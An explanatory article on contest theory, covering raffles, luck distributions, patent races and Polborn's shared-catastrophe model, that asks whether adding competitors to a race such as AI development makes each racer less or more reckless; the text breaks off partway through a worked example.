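# Why adding competitors can reduce each racer's incentive to take risks

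## Races, prizes and three meanings of risk

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend money, time or effort to win something that only some of them can have. Examples include patent races, lobbying campaigns, lawsuits, elections, bids to host the Olympic Games and the competition among companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In many such contests, adding a rival makes a little more effort by any one participant less likely to change who wins, so each participant has less reason to make that effort. We call this fall in the return on extra effort the dilution effect. It may not make a dangerous race safer, because adding rivals also changes the participants' total effort and the number of them who could cause an accident.

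Most people expect racers to be less careful when there are more of them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over several rounds, one commenter predicts that market pressure will push firms to release models even when they know that outsized harm is likely, as the commenter believes car and chemical companies have done before. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the political economist Wioletta Dziuda says, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes." Dziuda was describing a model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks.

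Yet one of the three, Polborn, had reached the reverse result a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he studied developers who could accidentally destroy one another and found that the danger was greatest when there were two. Psychologists have found a similar effect when nothing dangerous is at stake. In *The N-Effect*, Garcia and Tor asked people to try to finish an easy quiz among the fastest fifth. Those who believed they were competing in a pool of 10 finished sooner than those who believed the pool was 100.

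Polborn's two results can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about what a developer gives up by pushing harder. A raffle is enough to introduce the few terms from contest theory needed to see where the results diverge.

### A race with two racers

A racer is any participant in a contest for a prize, such as a firm, a state, an athlete or a player in an experiment. N is the number of racers. Suppose two racers compete for $100 by buying $1 raffle tickets, and the organiser draws one ticket. Each racer's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets sold. This is an example of a contest success function, the economists' term for a rule that turns everybody's efforts into each racer's chance of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the same rule to two political parties that buy advertising to win office.

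If each racer holds 10 tickets, the odds are even. An eleventh ticket costs $1 and raises its buyer's chance of winning to 52.4 percent, which adds $2.38 to the buyer's expected prize. That $2.38 is the marginal benefit, the gain in expected prize from pushing slightly harder while everyone else's effort stays the same. The racer buys the ticket because this benefit exceeds its price.

If the rival holds 16 tickets, a racer does best by buying 24, which cost $24 and bring in $60 on average. This is the racer's best response to 16. The best response to 25 tickets is also 25, so when both racers hold 25, neither gains by changing its purchase. A twenty-sixth ticket would cost $1 and add only 98 cents to a racer's average winnings, while buying one fewer would save $1 but reduce them by $1.02. Choices form an equilibrium when no racer can gain by changing its own choice alone. This raffle has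 only one equilibrium, but some games have several. In a dangerous race, the best equilibrium is the one with the lowest risk.

A racer's best response can fall as the rival's effort rises. Against 64 tickets it falls back to 16, and against 100 the racer does best to buy none, because competing is no longer worth the cost. Corchón notes the same pattern in the general formula. A racer may try hard against a close rival but give up against one who is far ahead.

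Both racers would also be better off if both spent less than they do in equilibrium. Each spends $25 for an even chance at $100 and comes out $25 ahead on average. If each bought only one ticket, the odds would be the same and each would come out $49 ahead on average. But a racer that cuts back to one ticket while its rival holds 25 has only a 1 in 26 chance of winning, so they would need a limit that binds them both. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita offers this as one reason AI companies might ask governments to regulate them, because a firm may want to go slower provided its rivals have to as well.

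Contest success functions differ in how much a lead is worth. Decisiveness, written α, measures how strongly a small lead in strength raises the chance of winning. At α = 0 the contest is a lottery in which everyone has equal odds, whatever they do. The raffle has α = 1, so a racer with twice as many tickets as a rival is twice as likely to win. At α = 2 that racer would be four times as likely to win, and at very high values the strongest racer is almost certain to win. Other functions measure a lead in time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a contest among three AI labs that depends on their arrival dates. With the numbers Gan chooses, a lab that arrives one year before two level rivals wins the commercial prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. The first lab to arrive can still lose, as one would expect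 in a market where customers can switch to a later product.

### Paying, gambling and endangering everyone

People use "taking risks" for at least three different things that a racer might do, and the number of racers affects them differently.

Risk can mean spending money to improve the chance of winning, as in the raffle, lobbying and litigation, where the money is gone whether or not the racer wins. Each racer takes less of this kind of risk as more racers join. In the raffle, a third buyer lowers each buyer's equilibrium purchase from 25 tickets to about 22, because the purchase equals the prize multiplied by (N−1)/N², where N is the number of buyers.

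A racer can also gamble, which means choosing a wider spread of possible results, both better and worse. Suppose the highest score wins, every rival will score exactly 50, and the organiser breaks ties at random. A racer that also chooses a certain 50 wins half the time against one rival and a tenth of the time against nine. A racer that tosses a coin for 0 or 100 has the same average score but wins half the time in either race. The coin toss therefore makes the racer five times as likely to win against nine rivals, but no more likely to win against one.

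A racer's rivals can gamble too, so a model has to allow for that. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets every racer choose any distribution of non-negative scores with a fixed average. It proves that extra entrants always widen the spread of scores that racers choose in equilibrium, as long as the number of winners stays the same. *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2022) finds the same tendency in the workplace, where candidates adopt high-risk strategies when many of them compete for a few promotions. A larger field can therefore make racers take more risk even as they spend less.

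The third possibility is that pushing raises the chance of a shared catastrophe, which would harm every racer, whoever caused it. In 1942 some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, which would have killed Americans and Germans alike. This kind of pushing may cost no money. In Polborn's model, a racer pushes by loosening the restrictions on its own technology, and only the danger deters it. How far it loosens them depends partly on its eagerness, π, which is the value it puts on winning divided by its loss from a catastrophe. A racer with π = 0.1 would find the catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good.

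The raffle also shows the effect of N here. In this version, tickets are free, every racer has 25, and taking a twenty-sixth carries a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster that is as bad for the racer as the prize is good (π = 1). With two racers, the extra ticket adds almost a full percentage point to the chance of winning, so it is worth the danger. With ten racers, the danger is the same but the ticket adds only about a third of a point, so it is not worth taking.

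That result depends on the model's assumptions, though. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also study a shared catastrophe, but in their model firms that spend more on speed have less to spend on safety, and adding firms increases the danger.

Some races do not fit neatly into any of the three meanings of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a laboratory race in which people choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe steps bring faster progress but build up a private risk, which falls on the racer who took them. The results are therefore better evidence of how people trade speed against their own safety than of how they would treat a danger to everybody.

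### Each racer, all racers and the danger

"Do more competitors make a race riskier?" can mean three things: does each racer push harder, do all of them together push harder, and does disaster become more likely? The answers can differ within a single contest. Going back to the raffle with $1 tickets, Corchón's formula for the equilibrium gives these figures, rounded to whole tickets:

| Racers | Tickets per racer | Tickets in total |
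|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

As the field grows, each racer spends less, but the group spends more in total. Ten racers together spend $90 competing for a $100 prize. The middle column shows how tempted a single company is to overspend, and the last column is the relevant one for waste.

"How hard each racer pushes" can mean the amount a firm spends on speed or the share of its budget, and these can move in opposite directions when budgets change. Suppose an industry has $100 million. Two firms with $50 million each might put 40 percent into speed, and five firms with $20 million each might put in 70 percent. Each firm's spending on speed then falls from $20 million to $14 million, even though its share rises and the industry's total grows from $40 million to $70 million. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reason about a fixed pool of this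 kind.

The chance of disaster depends on how the racers' separate choices combine, so neither column of the table gives it. Suppose that with two racers, each runs a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that with five, each is more careful and runs a 6 percent chance. If these are independent accidents, the total chance of disaster rises from 19 to about 27 percent, because there are more racers who could cause one. But if there is one hidden threshold, the same for everybody, and anyone crossing it causes disaster, then only the racer who goes furthest matters, and the chance falls from 10 to 6 percent.

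Polborn assumes a hidden threshold. In one version of the lab model, Gan examines something closer to independent accidents, with each lab carrying its own fixed hazard. The share of computing power that a lab puts into research can fall as labs join, but total risk still rose with every added lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as Polborn describes it, the first team to succeed ends the race, and only that team's safety precautions matter. So when each racer becomes more careful, the race as a whole can become safer or more dangerous, often depending on how accidents are assumed to combine.

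### The ordinary externality argument

The economics of pollution offers a respectable reason to expect racers to behave worse when there are more of them. Pollution is an externality, an effect of someone's activity that falls partly on others. Suppose the factories around a lake own its fishery in equal shares, and dumping a load of waste in the water saves a factory $20 in disposal costs but does $100 of damage to the fish. A lone factory would bear the full $100 and one of two would bear $50, so neither would dump. One of ten would bear only $10, so it would dump. The other nine have the same incentive, so all ten dump, and each saves $20 but loses $100.

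Each factory in the larger group bears less of the damage it does than the lone factory, even though its owner is no greedier. By the same argument, a developer of dangerous technology with many rivals bears a small part of the harm it risks and will take less care. A race adds a second externality, because anything that raises one racer's chance of winning lowers the chances of the others.

Gan's lab model includes both, and the first is easiest to see without the prize for speed. The labs still have a reason to hurry because they discount later profits by 0.25 percent a month. Under a common rule, the industry would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least 0.0025. If the labs decided separately, each would require a reduction of at least 0.0075 with three labs and 0.025 with ten. The required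 reduction grows in proportion to the number of labs because Gan's main version divides a given industry hazard among them. With more labs, each can remove less of that hazard by slowing down.

When each lab instead carries a fixed hazard of its own, the required benefit stops growing as labs are added. In the lake example, the owners share the damage to the fishery, so each owner's loss shrinks as their number rises. But a racer that sets off a fatal catastrophe loses its own life or its whole business, however many others do too; "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it. Two racers can still take risks that neither would take alone, because each ignores what the other would lose.

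One part of that loss does shrink as the field grows. A catastrophe deprives the racer of the prize it might have won, but with N racers its chance of winning is only one in N. This encourages carelessness, but Polborn shows that, in his model's best equilibrium, the dilution effect encourages care at least as strongly whenever no racer values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

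## Contest theory: how an extra rival changes the return on effort

The dilution effect can be strong, weak or absent. It starts small in the raffle, where a third buyer lowers each purchase only from 25 tickets to about 22. In other contests a new rival changes nobody's effort, and in some every racer tries harder. Anyone who argues that a larger field would restrain each racer therefore has to specify the kind of contest. The effect depends largely on how luck enters the result and on whether a racer can stop spending once somebody else has won.

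### The raffle, worked out

Economists call the raffle a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980. Suppose the prize is worth V dollars, a racer buys x tickets at $1 each, and its rivals hold Y tickets between them. The racer's expected profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x

Each extra dollar of spending adds about V·Y/(x + Y)² to the expected prize. This is the marginal benefit, and it shrinks as x grows. The racer goes on buying until the marginal benefit equals the $1 price of a ticket:

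V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1

In an equilibrium where all the racers buy the same number, the rivals hold Y = (N−1)x tickets and the whole field holds Nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(N−1)x/(Nx)² = 1, and therefore

x = (N−1)V/N²

For a $100 prize, this formula gives the purchases in the earlier table, from $25 each with two racers down to $9 each with ten. Together the racers spend (N−1)V/N, which gets closer to the full value of the prize with every new racer. Corchón proves that identical racers have no other equilibrium. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a longer formula for racers who value the prize differently, which reduces to this one when their values are equal.

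The pattern comes from how much a racer's chance of winning responds to effort. When a racer whose chance is p buys 1 percent more tickets, its chance rises by about p(1−p) percentage points. The gain is largest at even odds, where it is 0.25 points, and falls to 0.09 points for a racer with a 10 or 90 percent chance. Equal racers each have p = 1/N, and multiplying p(1−p) by V gives (N−1)V/N² again.

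A lone racer wins whatever it does (p = 1), so it spends nothing. Its effort rises from zero to $25 when the first rival enters, and falls only when a third or later racer joins. The dilution effect is therefore no reason to expect restraint when a monopolist first faces a competitor.

Racers often do not know how many rivals they have. If a racer is equally likely to face one rival or none, its marginal benefit from effort is half the usual amount, and it spends $12.50 in equilibrium. As rivals become more likely to take part, effort in a raffle first rises and then falls. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) attribute this pattern to the chance of racing alone.

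Each racer spends α(N−1)V/N², so spending rises in proportion to the contest's decisiveness, α. At α = ½, two racers spend $12.50 each and ten spend $4.50 each. These amounts are half the earlier ones, but each racer still spends 64 percent less when the field grows from two to ten. The formula fails if the contest is too decisive. At α = 2, three racers would each have to spend $44 for a one-in-three chance of $100, so any of them would do better to stay out.

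How much an extra rival reduces effort also depends on how quickly effort gets harder. A second raffle ticket costs the same as the first, but an athlete's tenth hour of training is harder than the ninth. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), which models a race with a swimming stage, equal racers each make an effort proportional to √(N−1)/N. The raffle gives the same formula if the cost of one more unit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made. Going from two racers to ten then lowers each one's effort by 40 percent, compared with 64 percent when that cost is constant, and the field's total effort triples.

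### Close finishes and the shape of luck

A raffle involves only one kind of luck. To study other kinds, economists use a model that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981, in which each racer's score is its effort plus a random amount of luck, and the highest score wins. Ryvkin and Drugov use it to work out how the number of racers, N, affects the effort of equally able racers.

Suppose all N racers make the same effort, and one then tries slightly harder and adds a point to their score. The point changes the result only if that racer would otherwise have lost by less than a point, which almost always means coming second in a close finish. Equal racers are equally likely to come second, so each one's return on extra effort is proportional to the frequency of close finishes divided by N. Adding a rival therefore lowers that return unless the frequency of close finishes rises by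 at least the same proportion as the number of racers.

With some kinds of luck, adding rivals doesn't change the return on effort. Suppose racers put in equal effort and luck adds between 0 and 100 points to each score, with every value equally likely. Two racers finish within a point of each other about 2 percent of the time. With ten racers, the top scores are closer together, and the winner's margin is under a point in roughly 10 percent of races. Each racer is the runner-up in half of the close two-person races and a tenth of the close ten-person races, so an extra point raises a racer's chance of winning by one percentage point in either case, from 50 to 51 percent or from 10 to 11.

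For a general formula, let f(x) be the density of luck at x, which measures how likely luck is to fall close to x, and let F(x) be the chance that luck falls below x. The gain in a racer's chance of winning per unit of extra effort is

b = (N−1) ∫ F(x)^(N−2) f(x)² dx

The term f(x)² measures the likelihood that the racer and one particular rival both have luck x. There are N−1 rivals to tie with, and F(x)^(N−2) is the chance that all the others are behind them. A new rival adds another possible tie but makes any given tie less likely to be for first place. Each racer increases effort until the cost of a little more equals b times the prize, so effort increases with b.

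If luck is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then f = 1 and F = x, so the formula becomes (N−1)∫x^(N−2) dx, which equals 1 for every N.

Exponential luck is usually small and occasionally large, with density f = e^(−x) and cumulative distribution F = 1 − e^(−x), so f = 1 − F. Writing u for F turns the formula into (N−1)∫u^(N−2)(1−u) du, which equals 1/N. The winner's average margin over the runner-up is the same in a field of any size, so adding rivals doesn't make close finishes more common, and nothing offsets dilution.

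The raffle fits the same scheme. An organiser could multiply each racer's tickets by a random number and give the prize to the racer with the highest product. If the random numbers follow the inverse exponential distribution, the odds are exactly those of the raffle. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, the logarithm of effort plus luck, where luck has a Gumbel distribution, with a single peak and a longer tail on the right. For Gumbel luck, f = −u ln u, and the formula gives (N−1)/N², the same fraction as before.

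Luck can also be concentrated near the top of its range, as in a gymnastics final where most routines go almost perfectly and a few go badly wrong. A simple example is F = x² between 0 and 1, with a density of 2x. The formula then gives 4(N−1)/(2N−1), which grows with N, so each racer puts in more effort as rivals join.

The table below shows b for these cases, as well as for the bell-shaped normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, in which very large strokes of luck are rare but not negligible. The scale of luck differs between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

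| Kind of luck | 2 racers | 3 racers | 5 racers | 10 racers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising density, F = x² | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Gumbel (the raffle) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Heavy-tailed, F = x/(1+x) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

In the normal row, going from two racers to three does not change the return on effort. The same is true for any symmetric luck, meaning luck that is as likely to help by a given amount as to hurt by it. A third racer gives each of the others a second rival to tie with, which doubles the number of possible ties. But a tie now matters only if the remaining racer is behind, which with symmetric luck happens in exactly half of them, so the two effects cancel. Ryvkin and Drugov credit this result to Gerchak and He (2003). It is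 a problem for anyone who expects a third developer to calm a two-way race, because under the bell curve, the most familiar model of luck, adding that developer does not reduce the return on effort.

Ryvkin and Drugov prove that, for any density with a single peak, each racer's effort either moves in one direction as N grows or rises to a peak and then falls. In one of their examples, a lopsided version of the logistic distribution, effort rises until there are four racers and then falls. If the density is also symmetric, adding racers beyond the second never raises effort. In a very large field, only the upper tail of the distribution matters, because the best of many rivals will almost certainly have been very lucky.

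Effort cannot hold steady or rise indefinitely as more racers join. Suppose the prize is $100, luck is uniform between 0 and 100 points, and each point of effort costs 5 cents more than the one before. An extra point is worth $1 to a racer, so each racer stops at about 20 points, having spent about $10. If twelve racers did this, each would win only $8.33 on average and would do better to make no effort. Ryvkin and Drugov's theorems assume that luck varies enough to make the race worthwhile for every racer, a condition that becomes harder to meet as the field grows.

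### Total effort and heavy tails

Adding racers can raise total effort even when each racer makes less, as in the raffle. Ryvkin and Drugov find that whether total effort rises or falls depends on the failure rate of luck, f/(1−F). Among racers whose luck is at least x, the failure rate measures how many have luck barely above x. If it rises with x, the luckiest racers are close together at the front, and if it falls, they are spread out and the winner tends to be far ahead of the runner-up.

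When costs are quadratic, so that each unit of effort costs a constant amount more than the last, total effort equals the prize multiplied by the average failure rate at the second-luckiest racer's luck. That racer is luckier on average in a larger field, so total effort rises with N if the failure rate increases with luck and falls if it decreases. The failure rate increases for normal, uniform and Gumbel luck, and total effort then also rises with N when costs curve upward more steeply than quadratic ones. The failure rate decreases for Pareto distributions, the standard example of heavy tails, and total effort then also falls with N when costs curve less steeply. With exponential luck the failure rate is constant, so total effort under quadratic costs does not depend on N.

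In the heavy-tailed row of the table, b is 2/(N(N+1)). With quadratic costs and a prize of 1, the racers' total effort is 2/(N+1), which falls from 0.67 with two racers to 0.18 with ten. The total falls despite the eight extra racers because each racer's effort drops by almost 95 percent.

Heavy tails may be common in races to invent something. Ryvkin and Drugov point out that a breakthrough typically follows many failed attempts, which gives inventions heavy-tailed values and financial returns. They suggest that a sponsor who wants to maximise research effort might therefore limit entry. The same reasoning would favour a crowded field if the concern were too much effort. But when they wrote, almost nobody had measured how the distribution of luck affects behaviour in real contests, so it is hard to say which row of the table describes a given industry.

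*Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) extends the heavy-tailed case by letting an organiser set a minimum performance and divide a fixed budget among those who reach it. With an increasing failure rate, the organiser gets the most effort by giving the whole budget to the best performer. With a decreasing failure rate, the organiser does best to pay the same amount to everyone who reaches the minimum. This removes the competition between them, which is a poor motivator when an outstanding stroke of luck usually decides the winner.

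A new racer also adds another draw of luck, so the winning result can improve even as everyone tries less. Ryvkin and Drugov calculate an example in which luck follows a Gumbel distribution. The winner's expected score falls over a certain range of field sizes because each racer's effort is dropping, but it eventually rises because the best draw of luck tends to be higher in a larger field. Lower effort by each developer would therefore not necessarily slow progress at the frontier.

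### Searching until something is good enough

Some racers decide how much effort to make as they go. A company, for example, may keep building prototypes until it has one it expects to win with. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses this kind of race. Each racer pays a cost c for every attempt, the quality of each attempt is random, and a racer can stop at any point and enter its result. No racer sees the others' progress. The best entry wins a prize W.

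If racers can make as many attempts as they like, in the symmetric equilibrium they all keep trying until a result reaches the same standard. An entry that only just reaches it is certain to lose, because every rival will enter something better, so stopping there is worth nothing. A racer at the standard is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so continuing must also be worth nothing. The expected winnings from another attempt therefore equal its cost, c. An attempt reaches the standard with probability q, and a result that reaches it wins the prize W with probability 1/N, where N is the number of racers. So qW/N = c, or q = Nc/W.

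With a $100 prize and $1 attempts, two racers each keep trying until they get a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 attempts on average. With ten racers, each stops at a result in the top 10 percent, after about 10 attempts. The dilution effect is stronger than in the raffle, where the same change cut spending from $25 to $9 each. In both cases the racers together spend an average of $100, the full value of the prize, so as a group they gain nothing from competing.

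A limit on attempts, such as a deadline, changes the result. Racers can no longer spend all their profits on more attempts, so each has some profit to protect. An extra rival still reduces each racer's share of the prize, which makes another attempt less attractive. But it also makes a mediocre result less likely to win, which is a reason to try again. Suppose each racer can make two attempts at $1 each and enter the better one. Under Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formula, each of two racers stops after the first attempt only if the result is in the top 10 percent. With ten racers the standard rises to the top 4 percent, and with eighty it drops to the top 75 percent.

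Total spending now rises with the number of racers too, from less than $4 with two to about $20 with ten and almost the whole $100 with eighty. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that when racers can enter the best of their attempts, and the limit on attempts is two or more, the standard rises with N up to some point and then falls, though in some cases it only rises or only falls. This corrects a 1995 analysis by Taylor, which left a term out of the derivation and concluded that the standard always falls.

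The contest model fixes the prize in advance and gives it to one winner. The paper mentions laboratories tuning the designs of their AI models as a similar search, but there a better result earns more and several firms can profit. Such a laboratory has some incentive to keep searching that additional rivals would not weaken.

### Patent races and the cost of losing

The longest-running disagreement over dilution concerns firms racing for a patent. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays a lump sum x for a research programme. The money buys a success rate h(x), the chance per unit of time that the programme produces the invention if it has not done so already. The first firm to succeed takes a prize worth V. If the rivals' success rates add up to a and firms discount the future at rate r, a firm's expected profit is

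V·h/(a + h + r) − x

When r is zero, each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' combined success rates, as with tickets in a raffle. An extra rival lowers that chance but not the firm's cost, which it has already paid. Loury finds that each firm invests less as more firms join, but the invention still arrives sooner on average because more programmes are running.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation that shares Loury's title, changed how the firms pay. Instead of a lump sum, a firm spends x per unit of time until somebody succeeds. Leaving out any fixed cost of entry, its expected profit is

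(V·h − x)/(a + h + r)

In Lee and Wilde's model, adding rivals lowers each firm's expected prize, but it also shortens the race and so lowers the firm's expected spending. The smaller expected prize is therefore not by itself a reason to cut back. They find that each firm spends at a higher rate as rivals join.

A firm spends more when it has more rivals because it gains more by winning now. A winner gets V but gives up its place in a race that it might have won later. That place is valuable when rivals are few, so the firm can work at a moderate pace. As rivals are added, the place loses value because somebody else will probably win soon. The net gain from finishing now is therefore larger, and the firm spends more to do so. In Loury's model a firm cannot respond in this way, because it chooses its spending once and for all before the race begins.

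An example compares the two results. Suppose the prize is $100 million, firms do not discount the future, and a firm's success rate per year is one-tenth of the square root of its spending in millions of dollars. Spending $16 million then gives a rate of 0.4 a year. In equilibrium, each model gives the following amounts per firm, in millions of dollars.

| Firms | Lump sum (Loury) | Spending per year (Lee and Wilde) | Average spending over the whole race (Lee and Wilde) |
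|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 22.4 | 4.7 |

With running costs, each firm in a ten-firm race spends at twice the rate of a firm in a two-firm race, but the average race lasts about two and a half months instead of a year and a half. Adding rivals therefore lowers each firm's total spending in both models, but the models differ in how it affects the pace of spending. Pace is likely to matter more than total spending to anyone worried that firms will skip precautions to save time.

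Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, traces the disagreement to the assumption about costs. She thinks Lee and Wilde's assumption is more realistic because a firm can stop developing something once a rival has patented it. In her own model, firms can adjust their spending continuously until a final date. If the patent gives complete protection, each firm again invests at a higher rate when it has more rivals. Ryvkin and Drugov cite a 2008 study by Vives for evidence that competition raises individual firms' investment in innovation. That fits Lee and Wilde's result better than Loury's, although competition in a product market can spur investment for other reasons.

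Most projects have both upfront and running costs. A company can stop paying for electricity when a rival wins, but it may be unable to recover the price of a specialised laboratory. The more of its spending it must commit in advance, the closer it is to Loury's case and the more an extra rival should discourage it.

Reinganum also shows that the effect of extra rivals depends on whether the winner keeps the prize. Suppose imitators can copy the invention immediately and earn as much from it as the inventor does. In her example, each firm's reward is then 4P/(N+1)², where P is the value of a full patent and N is the number of firms. The reward is 44 percent of P with two firms and about 3 percent with ten. Each firm invests less as rivals join, even though it can stop paying at any time, because the new rivals will share the market whoever makes the discovery.

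## A model in which one racer's recklessness endangers all

In a raffle or a patent race, a racer has to spend more to push harder. In Polborn's model, the deterrent is instead the danger of a shared catastrophe, and the dilution effect still applies. But his result that two racers are the worst number holds reliably only when racers move in small steps. A racer that can get far ahead in one step may have more to gain when there are many racers.

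### What each racer chooses

Each of N racers develops its own version of a new technology and chooses how reckless to be. Recklessness is a number x between zero and a maximum at which the racer imposes no restrictions. For an atomic bomb, x could be the size of the explosion, and for AI it could be how much a system is allowed to do on its own. The racers all choose at the same time.

There may be a threshold somewhere on this scale, and if any racer reaches it, all of them suffer the catastrophe. The function F(x) gives the probability that the threshold is no higher than x. F is zero up to some safe level and rises from there, though even at the maximum the technology may turn out to be harmless. F measures the racers' ignorance of where the threshold lies. Polborn points out that in any one simulation of a nuclear explosion, the atmosphere either catches fire or doesn't, so the doubt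 is about whether the physicists have chosen the right simulation.

The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest x. If one racer chooses 60 and the other nine choose 40, that chance is F(60), and it would still be F(60) if all ten chose 60.

If there is no catastrophe, the racers compete under the raffle's rule, with recklessness raised to the power α in place of tickets. Racer i wins with probability

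p = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

The winner gets π, the losers get nothing, and a catastrophe costs every racer 1. If S is the probability that no catastrophe happens, a racer's expected payoff is

S·p·π − (1 − S) = S(1 + πp) − 1

so each racer tries to make S(1 + πp) as large as possible.

A racer that is behind the leader can loosen its restrictions to raise p without changing S, so it will catch up. In any equilibrium where racers don't choose at random, they therefore all end at the same x, even if some are much more eager than others. Polborn proves that the most eager racer then determines which common levels of x can be equilibria. In the calculations below, every racer has the same π.

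### When a small push pays

Suppose the racers have settled at the same x, so that each has a 1/N chance of winning, and one of them considers becoming 1 percent more reckless. Its chance of winning would rise by about α(N−1)/N² percentage points, for the same reason as in the raffle, and 1 + πp would rise by π times as much. Dividing that second rise by the starting value, 1 + π/N, gives the percentage increase, which measures how tempting the extra recklessness is.

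The push also lowers the chance of survival. Polborn defines the survival elasticity, ε(x), as the percentage by which that chance falls when x rises by 1 percent. In his example, the chance is 60 percent at x = 100 and 58.8 percent at x = 101. The elasticity is 2, because 58.8 is 2 percent less than 60. In symbols, ε(x) = x·F′(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F′(x) is the slope of F at x.

A small push doesn't pay if survival falls by at least as large a percentage as 1 + πp rises. Any equilibrium below the maximum must therefore satisfy

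(N−1)/N² · απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

The temptation on the left is proportional to decisiveness, so racers take more risk when a small lead counts for more. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology and also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Polborn goes further and shows that for any positive π there is some α above which maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if every racer cares far more about survival than about winning. How large α must be depends on π. With two racers, a survival elasticity that never exceeds 1, and π = 0.1, the condition fails everywhere once α passes 42. If the racers barely care about winning, with π = 0.001, α has to pass 4,002, at which point almost any lead decides the race. A racer only 0.1 percent more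 reckless than its rival would then win 98 percent of the time.

### Why the second racer does the harm

With one developer, the left side of the condition is zero, so the developer stays at the safe level. Adding a second developer makes recklessness worthwhile, and adding more makes it less worthwhile.

When π = 0.1, going from two racers to ten reduces the benefit of a small push much more than it reduces the loss from a catastrophe. The push adds 64 percent less to the chance of winning, as in the raffle, while the loss, 1 + π/N, falls by only 4 percent, from 1.05 to 1.01. Together these changes reduce the temptation by 63 percent.

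Polborn also considers a version in which x is an investment that the racer has to pay for, which would work in the same direction. The price of a little more x doesn't depend on the number of rivals, just as the harm from the racer's own death doesn't, so it gives racers in a larger field no new reason to be more reckless. If the price is high enough, maximal recklessness is no longer inevitable in very decisive races, and racers who care much less about winning may stay behind the leaders. Polborn expects his other results to hold. In the later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, money for speed comes out of the safety budget.

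### The linear example

Polborn illustrates the condition with a simple danger function, F(x) = γx, in which each extra unit of recklessness adds the same risk, γ. The survival elasticity is then γx/(1 − γx), the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival. A racer stops gaining from a small increase in recklessness when these odds equal the temptation.

For two racers with π = 0.1 and α = 3, the temptation is 0.25 × 0.3/1.05, or about 0.071. Odds of 0.071 to 1 correspond to a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The same formula gives 6.1 percent with three racers, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten.

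A racer that is 10 percent more reckless than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time at α = 3 and 95 percent of the time at α = 30. The formula gives much higher risks at α = 30: 41.7 percent with two racers, 39.2 percent with three, 32.0 percent with five and 21.1 percent with ten. The racers take these risks even though they regard the catastrophe as ten times as bad as winning is good.

The danger per unit, γ, doesn't affect any of these results. In this example, if a safety advance halved γ, the racers would loosen their restrictions until they were twice as reckless and ran the same risk as before, unless they reached maximum recklessness first.

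Polborn concludes that having many developers is not necessarily bad for safety, because risk falls as their number, N, grows. But the condition he uses only rules out a racer gaining by taking slightly more risk, and a racer may also consider taking much more.

### Leaping ahead of the field

Polborn states elsewhere in the paper that an equilibrium must also survive larger increases in x. However, his proof that extra racers never worsen the best equilibrium assumes that if this equilibrium is below the maximum, a small increase in x there leaves a racer's payoff unchanged. That assumption may be false, because a common level of x can fail to be an equilibrium when a racer would gain from a large increase but not from a small one. The calculations in the rest of this subsection and the next use his payoffs but are not in his paper.

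Suppose ten racers, with π = 0.1 and α = 30, are all at the level of recklessness where the formula gives a 21.1 percent risk of catastrophe. If one becomes 10 percent more reckless, the risk rises to 23.2 percent, but that racer's chance of winning, if everyone survives, rises from 10 to 66 percent. If a win is worth 10 points and a catastrophe −100, the racer's expected winnings rise from 0.8 to 5.1 points, while the extra danger lowers its expected score by 2.1 points. The racer gains overall by being more reckless, so the formula's level is not an equilibrium.

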